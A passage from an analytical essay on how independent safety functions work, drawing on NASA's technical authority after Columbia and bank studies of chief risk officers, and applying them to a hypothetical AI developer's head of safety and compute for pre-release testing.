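| Who grants technical waivers? | The program | An independent authority | Warrant holders | Engineers at the centers, under the chief engineer |
| Who pays the checkers? | Mainly the programs they check | Headquarters | Headquarters | Institutional budgets separate from the project |
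| Where do they sit? | In center and program offices | Outside the program | Outside the project's chain of command | Often with the project |

The revision reduced the risk that a few warrant holders would lose touch with the work. Its weakness is that center directors want work from programs, so a director who backs an engineer against an important program may worry about the next contract, even if the engineer's own salary is safe.

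The arrangement faced a serious test that June, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on the tank. Griffin overruled them. He accepted that foam might damage the shuttle beyond repair, but reasoned that the crew could then shelter on the International Space Station until they were rescued. Scolese and O'Connor agreed that the crew would have this refuge and did not press their objection further. Discovery flew in July and landed safely.

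The safe landing does not prove that Griffin was right, since risky flights usually succeed. But the process had improved a good deal since 2003, when the engineers' worries never reached the people running the mission. This time two senior officials put their objection on record, and Griffin had to explain publicly why he was going ahead. Their independence still had limits, because the administrator could overrule both chains.

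Later evidence is mixed. In October 2017 the Government Accountability Office found that some people with technical authority over NASA's new Moon rocket and crew capsule also had program duties, including cost and schedule. It cited the Columbia findings and recommended that NASA stop combining the two roles. The conflict had returned fourteen years after the Columbia accident, probably because experienced engineers were scarce and it was convenient to give one person both jobs.

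In August 2024, by contrast, NASA decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station without the two astronauts who had flown up in it. Boeing believed the capsule was safe. NASA's leaders said they had the shuttle accidents in mind when they listened to engineers who were unsure about its thrusters. The capsule landed safely, so the caution may have been unnecessary, but this time the engineers did not have to prove the capsule was dangerous before NASA acted on their doubts.

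### Scoring the risk function at 72 banks

NASA has had too few accidents for anyone to estimate how much its technical authority reduces risk. Banks provide better data. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013, examined 72 publicly listed bank holding companies, the parent companies of American banks, which together held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007.

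Ellul and Yerramilli read these companies' annual filings from 1994 to 2009 and gave each one a yearly score. The score combines six facts:

- whether the company has a chief risk officer
- whether that officer is an executive
- whether the officer is among the five best-paid people
- how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance
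- whether the committee meets more often than average

The researchers set the weights using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination capturing as much as possible of the variation the six facts share. This meant they did not have to decide which facts mattered most.

Pay is a rough measure of power, but it is harder to fake than an impressive title, because paying a risk officer almost as much as the head of trading is expensive. Companies disclose pay only for their top five people. When the risk officer was not among them, the researchers assumed pay just below that of the fifth, which they reasoned would make any benefit of strong risk officers harder to find.

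The main measure of danger is tail risk. For each year, the researchers took the 5% of trading days on which a company's shares did worst, roughly 12 or 13 days, and averaged the losses. The typical figure was 4.7%. They then estimated an equation of this form:

Tail risk this year = α + β × score last year + other features of the bank + year effects

The other features include size, profits, bad loans and use of derivatives. β was negative in every main version of the regression, meaning that banks with stronger risk functions suffered smaller losses on their worst days. A one-standard-deviation rise in the score (a fairly large but ordinary difference between banks) was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk. In comparisons of each bank only with itself in other years, the figure was 13.2%. The average loss on the worst days would fall from 4.7% to about 4.4% in the first case and 4.1% in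 the second.

The effect was clearer in the financial crisis. Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. Their tail risk was 10.6% lower for each standard deviation increase in score. Ellul and Yerramilli also report that profits relative to assets were 89% higher, but they warn against relying on the size of the crisis figures. Average profits were low in those years, so a small difference could become a large percentage.

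Banks with high scores seemed at first to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, the assets at the center of the crisis, but this link largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for the very largest banks holding far more of them. The evidence that high-scoring banks lost less is therefore stronger than the evidence that their risk officers kept them out of the worst investments.

### Did cautious banks appoint strong risk officers?

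A bank with cautious leaders might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid dangerous loans, even if the officer had no effect. But a bank that plans to take big risks has more need of a strong risk officer, which could make risk officers look less useful than they are.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to distinguish between these possibilities using the Russian financial crisis of 1998, which caused heavy losses at many banks. If banks hired strong risk officers in response to danger, the worst-hit banks should have strengthened their risk functions most. They did not, and their risk functions scored lower than those of other banks in the following years. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly stable, which makes the cautious-bank explanation a serious one.

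Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of any fixed attitude to risk, but a bank may become more cautious and strengthen its risk function in the same year. To address this, the researchers predicted each bank's later score from how much other banks of similar size had raised theirs between 1998 and 2000. They reasoned that a bank's competitors may influence how it organizes risk management but should not directly affect its losses years later. Higher predicted scores were associated with lower risk.

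That assumption is reasonable but not certain. A 1999 law let banks expand into securities and insurance, and banks of similar size may have changed their businesses in similar ways afterward. If so, the prediction could reflect those changes as well as the risk function. Another test allowed a bank's past tail risk to affect both its current score and current risk, and the benefit remained. But the check on that test's assumptions gave a perfect result, which can mean that the check has too little power to detect a problem.

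Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot explain the whole relationship, which seems fair. Given their results, a strong risk function probably helps somewhat, but cutting losses on bad days by 5% or 13% would not have saved a bank heading for collapse.

### Reporting to the board

The six facts do not include whom the risk officer reports to. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board of directors had better share returns and higher returns on shareholders' money during the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Most banks still lost money for their shareholders, so the better returns were often just smaller losses. Standard measures of good governance, such as board independence,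 mostly did not help.

This fits the argument about managerial independence. A risk officer who reports to the chief executive has to persuade someone whose bonus may depend on the trade in question. But the study covers one crisis, and a board that wants to hear from the risk officer directly may also be more careful in other ways.

Ellul and Yerramilli found something similar when they split their score into two parts, the quality of the board's oversight and the risk officer's relative pay. Before the crisis, lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share returns were associated mainly with better oversight. Higher relative pay for the risk officer was associated mainly with higher profits. Over the longer period, when they compared each bank only with itself, neither part alone was reliably linked to tail risk. A well-paid risk officer may therefore need directors who understand the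 warnings. In about 69% of the yearly observations, no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance.

### Risk officers who brought more risk

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, studied the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010 and their holdings of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a currency or a loan. Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the newer and riskier kinds, including swaps and credit derivatives traded privately between two parties, but no more likely to use futures and forwards, which banks had understood for much longer.

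The researchers explain this partly by how chief risk officers (CROs) saw their job. During the boom of the 1990s, bank executives began to doubt that they needed people who warned of disaster. "CROs rebranded themselves," Kim Pernell, a sociologist and the study's lead author, told Newswise (2017). They offered to raise profits for a given amount of risk. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, new laws pushed banks to show that they took risk seriously, and many chief executives responded by promoting these experts.

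Suppose a bank has decided that it can afford to lose $100 million, and its current investments could lose $60 million. A traditional risk officer would welcome the $40 million cushion, but one who wants to maximize returns would see it as waste. She might buy a derivative that should cover $30 million of losses, so that the bank can expand until its investments could lose $130 million. On paper, the bank is exactly at its limit. But if the other party to the contract cannot pay in a crisis, the bank could lose $30 million more than it can afford.

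The second part of the explanation is what the researchers call organizational licensing. Once a bank had a senior executive in charge of risk, other managers may have felt free to be less careful because risk was now somebody else's job. The same thing could happen at Larch. Suppose Larch's researchers catch 60% of dangerous faults and a new safety team catches half of the rest. The share that gets through falls from 40% to 20%. If the researchers then relax and catch only 20%, the safety team still catches half of what remains, but 40% gets through, the same share as before Larch had the team.

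The pattern could also arise because banks that plan to trade complicated derivatives have good reason to hire a risk officer first. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations later had stronger risk functions. The size of a bank's derivatives holdings is also a poor measure of how much it could lose, because some contracts offset others. Pernell told the University of Toronto that Canada presents a puzzle, because many banks there appointed risk officers before the crisis without getting into nearly as much trouble. That suggests the effect of an appointment depends on the officer's goals or on who supervises the officer.

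An earlier paper, *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (Dobbin, 2016), also gives a role to other powerful groups, naming chief executives and fund managers in its title. If they wanted higher returns, a risk officer who promised to deliver them safely would have been easy to promote and hard to question.

### Whether the bank studies conflict

The three studies measure different things, which explains most of the apparent conflict.

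| Study | What it measures about the risk function | What it measures about the bank | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | The officer's rank and pay, and the board committee's experience and activity | Losses on the worst days, bad loans, profits | Stronger functions went with smaller losses |
| Aebi, Sabato and Schmid | Whether the officer reports to the board | Share returns and profits in the crisis | Reporting to the board went with better results |
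| Pernell, Jung and Dobbin | Whether the bank has a chief risk officer | Holdings of different derivatives | Having one went with more of the riskier kinds |

By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer or an equivalent, so differences between the banks that year must reflect the officer's standing and the board's oversight. A bank that created the job to satisfy regulators but kept the officer away from the board could fit both sets of findings, because it would have a risk officer, more derivatives and a low score.

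The studies still partly disagree, because four of the six facts in the score concern the risk officer, while Pernell and her colleagues think that promoting risk officers to more powerful positions was part of the problem. The other evidence on derivatives is unsettled. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) reported in an earlier version of their study that banks with higher scores traded fewer derivatives before and during the crisis, but they found no significant link in the later version. A powerful risk officer might help a bank avoid bad loans but also encourage it to buy complicated derivatives.

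Requiring banks to appoint a chief risk officer does not seem to have helped much. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required American banks above certain sizes to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* used the law as a natural experiment, since it made banks adopt arrangements they had not chosen. The results were mixed. Appointing a risk officer was associated with an increase in some measures of risk, including tail risk, and risk committees did not make banks safer. Banks may have complied only on paper, or appointed people without the skills to catch a serious problem.

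A company can also leave the job empty. Banking Dive reported that Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. The bank collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its investments. The vacancy suggests that the bank's leaders depended little on the position, though it did not cause the collapse by itself.

For an AI developer, the officer's goals may matter as much as the officer's rank. If Larch judges its head of safety by how quickly she clears models for release, she may become skilled at finding safeguards that justify going ahead, much as some risk officers used derivatives to make room for more lending. Giving her a rank close to the chief executive's would then make the problem worse. A board that understood the tests could notice this, particularly if it asked which models she had delayed and which results had worried her.

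### The shared resource in each case

NASA's engineers and the banks' risk officers usually did not manage the resource that everyone else needed. NASA's technical authority could refuse a waiver, but the shuttle program controlled the shuttles and the launch schedule. At banks, lenders and traders compete for capital, the money a bank can lose before it fails. Risk officers commonly set limits on how much each group may risk. The three studies do not record who allocates capital, so they cannot show what would happen if a risk officer allocated it.

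The NASA and bank cases support giving specialists standards, vetoes and an independent line to the board. They offer very little evidence on whether Larch's head of safety should run a pool of processors, because neither provides a way to measure the drawbacks of that custody.

Like Larch's processors, the military satellites and telescopes that might have photographed Columbia's wing were shared with other work, and the engineers could not order their use. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an agreement with the government's mapping agency to photograph every shuttle in orbit as a standard requirement, so that engineers would get the pictures whether or not managers thought they were necessary. It did not propose giving NASA's safety staff control of the satellites and telescopes. Larch could make a similar arrangement by reserving 8,000 processors for seven days whenever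 it finishes a model, before anyone asks whether that model needs a hacking test.
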